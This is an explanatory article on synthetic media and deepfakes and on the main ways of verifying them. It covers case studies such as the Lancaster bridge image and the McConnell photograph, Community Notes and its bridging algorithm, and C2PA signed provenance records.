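# Crowd checking, provenance networks and shared verification as responses to synthetic media

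## What synthetic media changes about evidence

Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Making a passable fake once took specialist skill, but now anyone with a phone can do it. People can also now dismiss a true recording they dislike by calling it fake. Platforms, camera makers, newsrooms and researchers have responded with ways to check what people see online, including corrections from ordinary users, signed records of a file's origin, networks of witnesses, and verification desks that many newsrooms share.

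### Why recordings counted as evidence

A photograph persuades because a camera records light from a scene, so something must have stood in front of the lens. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the evidentiary weight of photographs to this association with optical capture, and they point out that staging, darkroom editing and misleading captions complicated it long before AI. The time and talent needed for a convincing forgery were the public's main protection, so a viewer who assumed that an unremarkable news picture was real would usually have been right.

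Image generators remove most of that effort. The user describes a scene in plain language, fixes flaws over a few messages, and can easily discard failures. One person can also produce what look like several photographs of the same event. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent from one picture to the next. Agreement between pictures used to be decent corroboration, but as Wu and colleagues note, it is weak when the pictures share a source. A checker now has to establish first that the pictures came from different people. Some generators also search the web as they work, and can put a real street sign in the background of an accident that never happened.

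### Fakes believed, recordings doubted

In December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture on social media appeared to show a badly broken railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, delaying 32 passenger and freight services (1News, 2025). 1News described the picture as suspected AI, while *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents, describes it as AI-generated. A transport minister, Lord Hendy, later told Parliament that Network Rail had handled the image "like any unsolicited and unconfirmed report" (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). That seems the right policy, but it means that the harm came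 from the checking, since a railway cannot ignore even a flimsy report of a broken bridge.

Synthetic media also makes it easier to dismiss a real recording as fake. In 2019 the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney described the benefit a person gains by doing so as the "liar's dividend". Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new “fake news”* includes their argument that a public that has learned to doubt video will doubt authentic video too, which gives power to whoever has the most prominent opinion. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) define the term a little more broadly, as using the uncertainty that misinformation creates to one's own advantage.

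In September 2025, a video spread of someone throwing black garbage bags out of a White House window. President Trump told reporters that it was "probably AI-generated", although White House staff had already confirmed it (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags dropped out of a White House window...*). He added that people "blame AI" to cover up bad things. The incident was minor, but it is an unusually clear example of someone denying a video after the people best placed to confirm it had done so.

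A newsroom can make both errors in a single story, believing a fake and therefore calling a real recording fake. On October 10, 2026, Nafisa Fai, a candidate for chair of a county commission in Oregon, spoke at an event in Minneapolis in front of an American flag that hung upside down, often a sign of protest. Video of the speech spread among her opponents. On October 19, a local newsroom, the Oregon Journalism Project, reported that the video was a deepfake, after a campaign supporter sent it a different video in which the flag was the right way up. Readers questioned the conflicting images, and the newsroom obtained more. A day later it withdrew the story because the flag really had been upside down (Oregon Journalism Project, *Editor's Note, October 20*). The image it had published as proof had been manipulated (The Daily Chronicle, *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake*, 2026). Who altered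 it remains unclear. Fai denied sending the altered image and denied choosing the backdrop on purpose, and went on to win by 745 votes (Gibbs, *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins*, 2026).

### Four questions to ask of any item

"Is it real?" is a poor question because it runs several together. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the technical literature, argue for judging each method of checking by the particular claim it can support, and for keeping origin, factual truth, attribution and permission apart. For news and social media posts, where permission matters less, a workable version has four questions:

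1. Origin: where did the file come from?
2. Alteration: has anyone changed it since?
3. Caption: does it show what the caption says, at the place and time stated?
4. Wider claim: is the larger point that people use it to support true?

Authentication means establishing that a file comes from a stated source and has not changed since. Verification means finding out whether an item shows what someone says it shows, which often requires knowing its origin. Checking a wider claim that the item is used to support usually requires ordinary reporting. Whether the public believes the findings is a separate problem.

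A train video from Spain shows that questions about a video's origin, alteration, caption and wider claim can have different answers. On October 28, 2026, a high-speed train crashed at Urda, killing people. A video then circulated of passengers being jostled in a carriage, supposedly in the moments before the crash. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain* (2026) traces the footage to a passenger's Facebook post of February 2, 2020. The deception required no alteration, and an untouched copy of the 2020 file would pass any test for tampering. The caption was false because the footage was more than six years old. A fatal crash had happened at Urda, but the video was not evidence of it. If someone had used the clip to argue that the train was shaking violently before it crashed, that claim would have remained open.

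Miscaptioned media of this sort pair real footage with a false account of what it shows, or where or when it was filmed. They require no AI, so a detector of AI content would not flag them.

An altered picture can also show a real event. In January 2026, the White House shared a picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis after someone had digitally added tears and darkened the protester's skin (Poynter, 2026). The arrest did happen, so anyone who concluded from the alteration that it hadn't would have been wrong.

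### What viewers and detectors miss

Looking more closely does not help much. Jia and colleagues cite research in which people performed close to chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and sometimes rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. Those faces came from an older family of generators, so there is little reason to expect viewers to do better with faces from current generators.

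Detection software often does well on clean files and much worse on images that have been copied or reposted. In one set of tests in the same review, a 2024 detector judged 89.6 percent of images correctly overall, but only 64.3 percent after re-digitization (photographing the image off a screen, for instance). A 2023 detector scored 79.4 percent overall and 1.4 percent on re-digitized images. A 2020 method scored 75.4 percent overall and 79.5 percent on re-digitized images, so re-digitization doesn't always reduce accuracy. But a fact-checker with a screenshot of a repost will rarely know how accurate their detector is on images copied that way.

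Detectors also raise many false alarms when synthetic items are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recordings in a feed are synthetic, and that a detector judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 real recordings. About two in three flags are therefore wrong, and each wrong flag gives an argument to anyone who wants to deny that the recording is real. The 5 percent share is an assumption, but it has some basis. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, found AI-generated content in 5.06 percent of 91,452 posts on X that carried a user-written correction between January 2023 and January 2025. Their sample contains only misleading posts and ends before the current generators appeared, so the share in a feed today could be quite different.

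Journalists at a June 2026 workshop said that a 70 percent confidence rating that an image is not AI-generated was of little use to them, and that they often could not explain to readers where such a number came from (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*).

A forensic check that finds no sign of manipulation can still leave major questions open. The Democratic politician Jeremy Moss called a damaging audio clip manipulated or fabricated. Forensic specialists examined it for *The Washington Post* and found no evidence of either, according to a *Post* story that Jewish World Review reposted. But they could not establish who had recorded the clip, whether the voice was definitely Moss's, or whether someone had cut relevant context.

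### Watermarks, fact-checks and signatures

A picture posted on X on July 7, 2026 seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture, which traced it to OpenAI's own image generator. A watermark of this kind is a signal hidden in the content that a viewer cannot see but a matching detector can read. Finding one is strong evidence of where a picture came from, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because some generators add no watermark and a determined forger can remove one.

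On July 12 McConnell's office released a real photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Users quickly claimed that it was AI-generated or that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023, and X's chatbot Grok repeated the 2023 claim. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that some forensic tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability that AI was used, but none could prove the picture genuine.

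McCullough (2026) answered the rumor in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*. This is a fact-check, a published inquiry into one specific claim that gives a verdict and the evidence for it. McCullough looked for earlier copies of the photograph and found none. Pictures from May 2023 did show the senator in the same red checkered shirt, but under a suit jacket at the Capitol. Two forensics experts saw no sign of AI, and tools that check for OpenAI's and Google's markers detected none. The newspaper in the senator's hand was consistent with that day's *Washington Post* sports page, which is probably the best evidence of the date. The verdict on the rumors was "False". However, one of the experts, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, cautioned that there is no ironclad way to date a photo once it has passed through the internet. He recommended looking for other photos, but there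 were none, and the senator's office was the only source.

A digital signature could have supplied some of the missing proof. It begins with a hash, a short code that a formula computes from the contents of a file. Poynter likens the hash to a fingerprint. If someone brightens a face or changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches. The signer, or the signer's camera, combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then check the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed this exact file and nobody has changed it since. The check can't show whether the scene was genuine, because a camera will also sign a picture of a staged event. A signed picture from McConnell's office also might not have persuaded people who thought the office was lying.

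### What each remedy can answer

Community notes let a platform's users do the checking. On X, whose Community Notes system is the model, contributors write short corrections and rate one another's, and a note appears to everyone only if people with differing perspectives approve it. The method suits the caption question best, since someone in a large enough crowd may remember the train video from 2020. Contributors with good sources can also address the wider claim. They can pass on what an expert found about a file's origin or alteration, but their ratings can't authenticate the file.

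Signed records of origin show where a file came from and whether it has been altered. The main standard, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed history to a file. A record that includes a date can also help readers check captions. If the Spanish passenger's phone had signed the video in 2020, anyone who opened the record could have seen the year.

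Networks of independent witnesses check the event itself, using accounts from several people who were present or recordings from several devices. This provides evidence about the caption and part of the wider claim. The Oregon newsroom improvised a version of this when it looked for more images of the flag.

Shared verification institutions pool the specialists, tools and archives of many newsrooms and fact-checkers. They can work on all four questions, and the argument for sharing is mainly about cost. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video to quell rumors of his death, and people doubted the video too. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli said of the episode in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

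## The case for letting users check posts

One way to make verification easier is to give part of the work to people who already see the posts. Supporters of community notes argue that a platform's users can check far more posts than professionals can, and that people who distrust experts will more readily accept a correction from other users. They also value the fact that outsiders can inspect the process.

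One argument for letting users check posts is scale, because there are few professional fact-checkers. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. Users of X, some working through AI systems, proposed 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A crowd also has knowledge that no newsroom has on staff. Some of its members may live near the railway bridge in Lancaster, for instance. In countries where fact-checkers face threats, contributors can work under pseudonyms.

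Legitimacy matters because a correct verdict can still fail to persuade. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff describing the original system, cites survey research in which about 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favor one side. A community note appears only after people who usually disagree have approved it. It normally gives a reason and a source rather than a one-word verdict, and the post stays up for readers to judge.

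X publishes its scoring code and the notes and ratings it scores, so an outsider who suspects bias can rerun the scoring. Laprevotte used the data to test a different publication rule and found 35,945 notes that X had left unpublished even though their ratings were stronger than those of notes it had published before. When X showed notes to users at random, 85.8 percent of their ratings of these unpublished notes were favorable, compared with 86.5 percent for notes that X published but the new rule would have held back.

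*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok all say they built on X's algorithm but that, unlike X, none of them releases its code or data. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, reports that Meta offers a dashboard with links to about 40 recent notes, and that its Oversight Board says Meta promised data "on par" with X. The dashboard falls well short of that.

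### From Birdwatch to four platforms

Twitter began the Birdwatch pilot in January 2021 with volunteers in the United States and at first kept their notes on a separate site. In the first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes. A small random group of US users began to see notes on posts in March 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and Birdwatch soon became Community Notes. By the end of the year, users around the world could see the notes. X published 91,670, or about 11 percent, of the notes that Laprevotte studied.

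YouTube announced its own test of user-written notes in June 2024. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* suggested using them to tell viewers when someone has passed off older footage as a current event. The program has stayed narrow. According to YouTube's *Write notes on videos*, only English-language users in the United States can write notes, and they have to join a waitlist. The outside evaluators who give feedback on YouTube's search results rate the notes, rather than ordinary users, so the argument from legitimacy applies less well here.

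TikTok announced its version, Footnotes, in April 2025, and US users began to see footnotes that July, when it was still a pilot. Nearly 80,000 people had qualified as contributors by then, according to Presser (2025), TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety.

Meta went furthest, announcing in January 2025 that notes would replace its professional fact-checking program in the United States. Notes now run there on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, and it said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this comes to 0.036 published notes per contributor, so the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how many people actively contribute.

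Meta also says it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did under the old program. That may well be true, but the notes mostly go to different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reports notes on only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. People can sign up, but Meta doesn't display any notes yet, and professional fact-checking continues. The company intends to move away from professional fact-checking once it is confident that notes work. Its Oversight Board wants it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In a March 2026 opinion, the board had argued that notes need active contributors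 and have worked best where civil society is strong. Contributors also need independent media to cite, which seriously limits a crowd's ability to stand in for journalists where there are few of them.

### From a request to a published note

On Meta's apps, any user can request a note on a post, and contributors can also choose posts themselves. Contributors must be adults with an account in good standing that is more than six months old and has either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, according to Meta's guide, *Community Notes*. A note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists similar entry rules for X. X also has writers label the problem with the post, and one of the labels is "manipulated media" (Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*).

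At this stage only contributors can see the note. They rate it as helpful or not helpful, and on X they can also choose "somewhat helpful". Meta ignores a contributor's ratings until that contributor has submitted ten. A scoring program then looks for agreement among people who have disagreed in the past. If it finds enough, the note appears under the post for everyone, though X first waits another 30 to 60 minutes.

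The post's author can't remove a published note, though on Meta's apps they can ask for a review by different contributors. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes, although it did reduce the reach of posts rated "false" under its old fact-checking program. A published note can also disappear and come back as more ratings arrive. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, and Meta locks it two weeks after publication.

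### How the scoring works

If a simple majority decided, the larger side would win every time. The Birdwatch pilot at first required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful", but an organized group could still push a note over that line. Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Wojcik and colleagues give its core as a formula for predicting how a given person will rate a given note:

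> predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor and note factor place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note intercept, which serves as the note's score, is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

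The program starts from a table of who gave which rating to which note, and adjusts all its numbers until its predictions fit the table as closely as possible. The table doesn't include party affiliation. The scale of viewpoints on X probably tracks political leaning, although nothing in the method requires it to. Augenstein and colleagues object that platforms define "diverse perspectives" only as a history of disagreeing about notes.

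The 2022 version displayed notes with an intercept of at least 0.40 and labelled those at −0.08 or below "not helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, contributors are equally generous, and half of them have a factor of +1 and half have −1. Note A appeals to the +1 side, whose members rate it 0.9 on average, while the others rate it 0.1. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.6 and −0.2. The note's intercept is the midpoint of those two numbers, 0.2, and its factor is half the distance between them, 0.4. Both sides rate Note B 0.8, so its intercept is 0.5 and its factor is zero.

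Now suppose that 90 percent of the people who rate Note A come from the friendly side.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, +1 side | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average rating, −1 side | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Raw approval | 82% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher raw approval, at 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), but only Note B is displayed. If the friendly side supplied 95 percent of Note A's raters, Note A's raw approval would rise to 86 percent, but its intercept would still be 0.2. Note A would then have passed the pilot's old 84 percent rule, which Note B would have failed.

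The real program also penalizes large values when it fits the numbers, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. With *k* real ratings, Note B would score 0.5 × *k*/(*k* + 8.97), so it would need 36 ratings in the same pattern to reach 0.40. Many notes never receive that many. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes that failed only on the intercept would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had.

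The 0.40 threshold still applies in X's main scorer, but a note's factor must now also be between -0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings must outnumber the unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. Since late 2025 X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main scorer has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main scorer, which was only moderately accurate, 59.2 percent of the notes X had published passed both the intercept and factor tests.

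### Carrying a note to other copies

A popular fake can turn up in thousands of posts, and contributors can't write a note for each. In 2023 Twitter began letting experienced contributors mark a note as about an image rather than a single post. The note then appeared on every post that the system recognized as having the same image (Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*). Social Media Today reported that X later did the same for video and named AI-generated clips as one use. The matching was unreliable at first. Early in the Israel-Hamas war, even after X had announced improvements, ProPublica found images and videos that had a note on one post but not on another.

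On Meta's apps, raters decide whether a note also belongs on identical or nearly identical posts. Meta's guide describes this matching step, although Mündges, writing two weeks after Meta updated the guide, says every duplicate has to go through the whole process again. His larger point still holds, because a note stays within one app and follows copies of a post, whereas Meta's software could spread a fact-checker's label to other posts that made the same claim. Mündges contrasts the 50,000 US notes with more than 49 million items that Meta labeled in the European Union in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts notes and the other counts every labeled copy, but matching probably accounts for much of the gap.

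Matching works better for notes about AI-generated pictures than for notes about false captions. If a picture is AI-generated, so is every copy of it, and the same note can go on all of them. A note about a false caption may not apply to a copy with a different caption. "This is not the Urda crash" would be useful on most copies of the Spanish train video, but confusing on a post that gave the correct date. Asking raters about the copies, as Meta does, seems a sensible precaution. Matching also multiplies mistakes. If contributors had agreed that the genuine photograph of Mitch McConnell was AI-generated, the software could have put that false note on every copy.

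### How accurate are crowds and their notes?

The usual evidence for crowd checking comes from experiments with small, politically balanced groups. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues had laypeople rate the accuracy of news headlines. As Wojcik and colleagues summarize it, the groups' ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. Augenstein and colleagues cite a finding that 20 to 30 people with diverse politics can reach accurate verdicts faster than experts.

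Other experiments are less encouraging. Wojcik and colleagues cite research suggesting that well-informed crowds do worse than professional fact-checkers even with help from algorithms, though they also cite an experiment in which a large enough panel of informed laypeople beat three expert journalists. Some of the fact-checkers' advantage may come from "lateral reading", the habit of leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. In the experiments, researchers also choose the items and can balance the group, whereas Birdwatch users picked what to rate and tended to choose posts from the other political side.

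Studies of actual notes provide more direct evidence. In a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X to be accurate. The result is impressive, but vaccines are a favorable subject because contributors can link to a large published literature. Laprevotte also cites a comparison in which Birdwatch notes and professional fact-checks agreed far more often than they disagreed.

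Twitter's researchers tested whether notes inform readers and appeal to both parties. They showed some users a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. In December 2021, among 7,387 respondents, those who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22 percent for notes chosen under the 84 percent rule. Republicans rated the algorithm's choices as helpful about 10 percentage points more often than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points more often.

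A larger survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a smaller reduction of 26 percent, and the notes' effect did not differ significantly between the parties. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats called the notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The company was testing its own product, and the results measure persuasion rather than accuracy. Still, they support the claim that bridging finds notes with wider appeal than a raw vote does.

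### Does agreement show that a note is true?

People who disagree about politics can still be wrong about the same thing. Augenstein and colleagues go further, arguing that community notes treat facts as a matter for consensus and negotiation. Wojcik and colleagues concede that large groups may well rate a misleading note as helpful if it fits what they already believe.

The best reply is that agreement is evidence of truth, and its strength depends on why people agree. Suppose each side wrongly approves 30 percent of false notes. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 percent of false notes will get approval from both. If their mistakes are identical, 30 percent will, so requiring agreement screens out no more false notes than one side would alone.

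When political loyalty causes most of the errors, agreement between the parties should be a good sign of accuracy, because the two sides will tend to err in opposite directions. It also helps if raters can check the evidence themselves. For example, anyone who opens the passenger's 2020 Facebook post can see that the Spanish train video is older than the crash.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when everyone relies on the same bad source. For one day in October 2026, a note wrongly calling the video of Nafisa Fai's upside-down flag a deepfake could have linked to a local newsroom's report, and raters from both parties might reasonably have approved it. The 2022 scoring rules would have made such an error harder to correct. They excluded raters whose early judgments matched the provisional result less than 66 percent of the time, which could exclude people who were often right when most others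 were wrong.

An accurate note stays hidden if one side won't accept it, which Mündges describes as a veto for partisans. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Indicator she worries that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted". The designers knowingly chose to miss good notes rather than publish bad ones. That is reasonable for a label that millions of people may see, but it means readers can infer almost nothing about whether a post is true when it has no note.

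Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which is a looser test than accuracy. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes from Meta's apps in the month before the November 2026 US elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and some of those corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many of the notes weren't fact-checks, and often gave opinions or unnecessary context.

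### What can a crowd know about a synthetic image?

Adding more people doesn't help much if they only look at the picture. Averaging many guesses cancels out random errors, but it can't supply information that none of the guessers has. If people do little better than chance at spotting a synthetic face, a thousand of them may share the same false impression. The experiments with balanced crowds don't settle whether crowds can spot synthetic images, since many tested headlines or short passages of text.

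A crowd can add knowledge from outside the picture. A resident of Lancaster could photograph the intact bridge. Someone else might find an earlier copy of an image, or notice that a street sign belongs to another town. A contributor could also run a suspicious picture through OpenAI's checking tool and report that it contains the company's watermark, which a rater of any party could confirm. The corrected posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied show that contributors do address this kind of content.

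Contributors have more difficulty when the evidence isn't online. They can't usually get the original file from the person who made it, and few will track down a witness or call a forensics lab. Augenstein and colleagues write that crowds tend to rely on existing work by professional fact-checkers in such cases. With the McConnell photograph, for example, contributors would have had little independent evidence to cite until the fact-check appeared and they could link to its findings. Replacing the professionals with a crowd would therefore remove some of the evidence the crowd needs.

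Even when a note establishes where an image came from, readers may still believe the image's message. In the Twitter surveys, notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect some readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth. Someone who learns that a picture of a disaster is synthetic could likewise go on believing that the authorities are hiding real ones.

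## The case for signed records of origin

Contributors to community notes usually start with a copy of a file that has lost its history, and have to work out where it came from. Supporters of signed records want that history to stay attached to the file. They argue that nobody can catch every fake, so honest sources should be able to prove which recordings are theirs.

In April 2022 a video with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas region. The BBC hadn't made the video. Laura Ellis, its head of technology forecasting, said in an article from IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, that all the BBC could do was "tweet denials". A denial misses many of the people who saw the fake, and it gives the people it does reach nothing they can check for themselves.

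*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains why detection can't fill the gap. Microsoft helped found C2PA and is hardly neutral, but the report openly describes the technology's weaknesses. By its rough estimate, good proprietary detectors are right about 95 percent of the time when they know the generator and nobody is trying to fool them. Under attack, some detectors catch fewer than 30 percent of deepfakes. People also trust better detectors more, so the fakes those detectors miss do more harm.

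The value of a signature doesn't depend on how convincing fakes look. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against the claim that a real recording is fake. That is a little too strong, since other images settled the argument about Nafisa Fai's flag. But many recordings have no other record of the same event to compare them with.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

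Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flood with a camera that writes Content Credentials, the signed provenance records defined by the C2PA standard. The camera first writes statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every record. One gives the action, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, the hard binding, contains a hash of the picture. The camera would normally add a thumbnail and details of its model, according to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*.

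The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim with its secret key. This one signature protects both the picture and the assertions. If someone changes an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the claim makes the signature invalid. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, which the camera stores inside the image file.

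On its own, the signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the file. A certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, ties the key to a known product. Checking tools use a trust list of the authorities they accept. Web browsers use the same method to check whether a site belongs to your bank.

Certificates expire, so the camera may get a time stamp from a time-stamping authority, confirming that this exact file and its record existed at a given moment. If the camera has no internet connection, someone can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid. A time stamp gives the latest possible date for a picture, so one from 2020 would have shown that the Spanish train video was older than claimed. It can't prove that a picture is recent, because anyone can put a new stamp on an old picture.

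Back in the newsroom, an editor crops and brightens the flood picture in Photoshop. The software checks the camera's record before making these changes, which break the camera's hash by design. It then writes a new manifest with the edits, a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the camera's record in it as an "ingredient". A collage would have several ingredients, and the prompt given to an image generator can be one too. The newsroom can also redact sensitive details, such as a witness's identity, and the record then shows that something is missing.

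C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that an edited file doesn't usually contain the original pixels, so a reader's tool can't repeat the check on the camera's hash. It has to rely on Photoshop's note that the check succeeded. A long history is therefore only as reliable as the software that handled each step. Steps may also be missing. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the next program that does can still sign the result, and C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop. That seems too trusting, since the signer may not know about the crop.

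The newspaper adds its own name and publishes the picture. When a reader opens it in an app that supports the standard, the app checks the signature, traces the certificate to the trust list, computes the picture's hash, and compares it with the one in the record. If every check passes, the app can show an icon that opens the picture's history.

### What a record proves, and what its absence proves

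A valid record proves that nobody has changed the file since the last signature and that the signer's certificate came from an approved authority. It doesn't prove that the record's assertions are true or, as Jia and colleagues note, that the event took place. The photographer could have pointed the camera at a fake on a screen.

A missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because most honest people have no reason to think about provenance when they take a picture. Their phone may not write records, or a website may have removed the record on upload. A screenshot also doesn't keep the original picture's record.

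Supporters disagree about whether a missing record should count against a file. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust files without Content Credentials, and explains that it doesn't want a two-tier system in which unsigned files are always less trusted. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that a file might not be trustworthy (IPTC, 2026).

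The earlier feed of 1,000 recordings, 50 of them synthetic, shows what that would take. If no fake carries a valid camera record and only 5 percent of the genuine recordings do, about 952 files have no record, and 5.2 percent of those are synthetic, barely more than the 5 percent in the whole feed. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings had a record, only 145 files would lack one, and 34 percent of those would be synthetic. Even then, about two in three unsigned files would be genuine, and they would tend to come from people with older devices or good reasons to avoid being traced. Young and colleagues raise the case of citizens who film atrocities without any provenance tools.

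C2PA's position therefore looks sounder for files in general, but IPTC's hope is more realistic for a single publisher that signs everything. If viewers knew that every BBC video carried a BBC signature, an unsigned one would at least be worth checking, although an honest copy could have lost its signature.

### Why everyone has to take part

The flood picture needed a camera that wrote a record, software that preserved it, a publisher that didn't strip it out, and an app that displayed it. If any of them fails, the reader sees an ordinary picture. Provenance is therefore a network in the economic sense, because photographers gain little from signing until platforms display signatures, and platforms have few signatures to display until photographers sign.

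The members are at least in place. By July 2026 C2PA's steering committee included Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and more than 400 other organisations had joined. IPTC's list of working products from that month shows how far each part of the chain has got:

- **Cameras:** Leica and Nikon sell high-end models that use older versions of the standard. Canon offers a system for news organisations on its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and Sony supports two still cameras and a camcorder.
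- **Phones:** Google has added Content Credentials to its Pixel range. Samsung applies them on the Galaxy S25 to images edited with AI.
- **AI generators:** OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all put them in the content that their systems generate.
- **Editing software:** Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere support them.
- **Platforms:** LinkedIn shows them to users. TikTok reads them to label AI-generated uploads, and YouTube uses them to mark some videos as captured with a camera.

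France Télévisions was the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*. Viewers can find signed versions of its 1pm and 8pm programmes on a dedicated page. Signing for live broadcasts had been specified and demonstrated as of July, but no service was in regular use.

This is real progress, but a list of products doesn't show how often a record survives from camera to viewer. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026), a trade report on an April summit in Toronto, concludes that most news organisations can't yet maintain an unbroken chain. Older software strips out the records, and converting a video to another format changes the file so that its hash no longer matches. The networks that deliver the files may also drop the record. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated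 a complete chain using a Sony camera, Premiere, CBC's own signing tool and a compatible video player. However, CBC had to build part of the chain itself, which many local newsrooms couldn't do.

IPTC estimates that a certificate costs a publisher hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the cost of signing content comes from fitting signatures into the newsroom's existing systems.

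### Who may sign?

If anyone could issue a certificate that tools accepted, a forger could get one in the BBC's name. The controls on certificates were loose for most of the standard's life. Kaptur reports that joining the interim trust list required little more than emailing a certificate.

C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026, and is replacing it with an official one. The new list is part of a conformance programme, opened in June 2025, for products that write records, products that check them, and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation. C2PA publishes the names of the products it accepts. *Raising the bar for trust*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the technology, compares the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices.

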